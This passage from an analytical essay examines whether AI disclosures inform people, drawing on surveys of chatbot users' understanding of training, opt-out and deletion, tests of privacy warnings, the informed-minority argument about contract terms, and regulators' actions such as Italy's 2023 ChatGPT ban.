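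The respondents compared an ordinary card with two interactive versions. They found the ordinary card concise, complete and readable. A few really liked the more elaborate interactive card, but most found it overwhelming, and several suggested offering it as an extra for advanced readers.

These are preferences, and eight people are too few to represent the users of a site with millions of models. Hugging Face did not test what anyone had understood. A better test would give people a card and a task, ask whether the model was suitable, and check their answers against the model's performance. An interactive card might do well on that test even if people found it tiring, because they could test the model's weaknesses themselves. The trial that linked new cards to downloads doesn't show what people understood either, because it measured what they did.

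### What chatbot users know about training

Surveys disagree about how many users know that companies train models on their chats. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in mid-2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. Most didn't know that companies could train models on their data or that users could opt out. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 75.8% of respondents had already heard of companies training on chats.

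The questions probably explain much of the gap. Malki and colleagues defined model training at the start of their survey because people in a pilot study had not known the term. They also suspect that many respondents were thinking of companies using data to improve an app in general. Awareness has apparently remained low. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* reports that 53% of respondents in 2026 did not know, or were not sure, that companies use their conversations for training. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and benefits from such findings, so its figure warrants some caution.

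Fewer people know what they can do about it. Only 28.9% of Malki and colleagues' respondents knew they could opt out of training, and 7.1% (15 people) had done so. The researchers then showed everyone an invented settings page and asked what opting out would most likely do:

| Belief about opting out | Share |
|---|---|
| Stops future training, but what the model has already learned remains | 54% |
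| Stops future training and removes what the model has already learned | 36% |
| Has no effect | 10% |

The first answer is correct. People had similar misunderstandings about deletion. About 43% thought that deleting their chats would, within days, remove what the model had learned from them. Companies can delete a stored conversation, but removing its influence from a trained model is very difficult.

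This survey didn't show anyone a privacy policy, so it doesn't establish that people misread one. Reading one might not have helped much, since according to Malki and colleagues, no popular chatbot's interface, policy or help pages adequately explain that a model can retain what it learned from a deleted chat. The problem here seems to be inadequate disclosure as well as people not reading it.

The low opt-out rate doesn't necessarily mean people were uninformed. Nearly three quarters of respondents were only slightly concerned about training, or not concerned at all. Among the 61 people who knew about the opt-out, at least two thirds had not used it. If everyone had known about it and opted out at the same rate as those 61, the opt-out rate would have risen from 7% to at most about 25%. Even 25% is probably too high, since people who care about privacy are more likely to have found the setting.

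People may care about privacy and still not mind their chats being used to train models. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. The researchers describe a stark disconnect between these concerns and people's behaviour. But someone could be horrified at the thought of an employer reading a conversation and have no objection to it being used for training.

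### Notices at the moment of use

A warning may have more effect if it appears when someone is about to share something. *Understanding Users’ Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tested a panel added to a simulated version of ChatGPT. When a user tried to send a message, the panel stopped the message, highlighted information that might be sensitive, and offered to remove that information, replace it with something false or make it more general. The panel also pointed users to two of ChatGPT's existing privacy controls.

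Participants used the simulation with and without the panel, and the researchers found that the panel increased awareness and encouraged people to protect their information. Part of the effect may have come from asking participants to explain their thoughts aloud, which probably makes people think harder about what they type. The panel also interrupted people and gave them a quick remedy, so the result doesn't show that information alone would have changed their behaviour. People might start dismissing the panel after a few weeks, as they do with cookie banners.

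*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes saving people's attention for terms they wouldn't expect. Companies would have to find out what customers believe about a contract. They could enforce an unexpected and unfavourable term only if it appeared in a warning box, which would have a standard border and list the most important terms first. The box would leave out terms that matched customers' expectations.

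Malki and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot's warning box would first cover staff reading conversations, deletion and opting out. Only about 40% of their respondents had heard that staff might read conversations, and many misunderstood deletion and opting out. The box might not need to mention training on chats, because three quarters had heard of it. It is uncertain whether people would read the box, since warning boxes were among the ideas Ben-Shahar and Chilton set out to test.

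### Can a few readers protect everyone?

Defenders of disclosure argue that even if most people don't read the terms, a few careful readers may be enough to protect the rest. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde made this case in 1979, and economists call it the informed-minority argument. Suppose some buyers read the terms and refuse to buy if the terms are bad. If a seller can't tell these buyers from the rest, it has to offer everyone the same terms, and it may offer good ones to avoid losing the readers. American courts have used similar reasoning to enforce terms that most buyers never read.

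The number of readers needed depends on what good terms cost. If readers always walk away from bad terms and everyone else buys regardless, the seller does better with good terms when

share of readers > (cost with good terms − cost with bad terms) ÷ (price − cost with bad terms)

Suppose a program sells for $100 and costs almost nothing to copy, and good terms cost the seller $20 per customer. With 100 potential buyers, good terms earn the seller $8,000. If ten of the buyers read the terms, bad terms drive those ten away but still earn $9,000 from the other 90. Good terms earn more only if more than 20 of the 100 buyers read the terms.

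Bakos and colleagues assumed that providing a licence term would cost the seller 20% of the price, based on what software companies charged for a year of maintenance and support. About 20% of buyers would then have to read the licence for the seller to offer that term, or 200 times the share observed. A cheaper term would need fewer readers, but with one reader per thousand, it would have to cost the seller less than 0.1% of the price.

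Buyers might instead learn about bad terms from reviews. The researchers checked visits to 25 popular websites that were likely to discuss licences, including consumer and technology sites. Across 148,552 visits to the software companies, they found only three shoppers who had looked at pages with information about licence terms.

The strongest evidence on the other side is Marotta-Wurgler's earlier finding that some software licences are less harsh than the law allows, though nearly all favour the seller. Bakos and colleagues accept that something may restrain sellers, and suggest concern for reputation as the most likely alternative to an informed minority.

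Chatbots have a larger minority of attentive users, but the opt-out weakens their influence. The argument assumes that a company can't separate readers from non-readers, and an opt-out setting lets it do so. The company can stop training on the chats of the 7% who object and continue with the other 93%. Careful users protect themselves but put little pressure on the company to change the default.

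Large business customers can demand better terms, but a developer can give them a separate contract, so their gains need not reach ordinary users.

### Regulators, researchers and journalists

A disclosure may have an effect even if only one specialist reads it, and that specialist need not be a customer. A regulator can fine the company, and a journalist can embarrass it.

The clearest AI example is the Italian regulator's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI then expanded its privacy policy and explained how to opt out of training. The regulator later fined OpenAI €15 million. According to Tao and colleagues, it found that OpenAI had processed users' data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed them. OpenAI had changed its documents long before the fine, so the ban and the regulator's demands are more likely than the fine to have caused the changes.

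The regulator got a better disclosure and a way for users to opt out, but more than a year later, most of the regular chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's survey still didn't know they could. The changes mainly benefited people who went looking for them.

Researchers have also gotten companies to disclose more by sharing their draft scores from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, though this doesn't show that any company changed how it built or tested its models.

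Specialists can act on a false statement more easily when it is specific, even though precise wording made no measurable difference to ordinary readers in Strahilevitz and Kugler's experiment. The SEC's case against Presto Automation would have been much weaker if the company had written only that its technology "may reduce" the need for human order-takers.

Some information also reaches users second-hand. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 26.1% said they had learned about a chatbot's privacy practices from blogs or forums, and half of them had not read the policy. About 24% of respondents had read it, and adding those who had only used blogs or forums raises the share who had looked into the subject to 37%. These figures are self-reported, and a blog post can be wrong or out of date. Still, journalists and bloggers seem to reach chatbot users more often than licence reviews reached software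 buyers.

Specialists also miss things, as investors missed informative edits to annual reports. They need a reason to read a particular document, and regulators and reporters may never look at a small company's chatbot policy.

Specialists and ordinary users also need different texts. The shop's customers learned most from four short points on the checkout page, but a researcher checking a safety claim needs the test conditions and the unfavourable results. Replacing a long document with a simple one would make specialists' work harder. A company could publish both, but someone would then have to check that the short version didn't leave out the unfavourable results.
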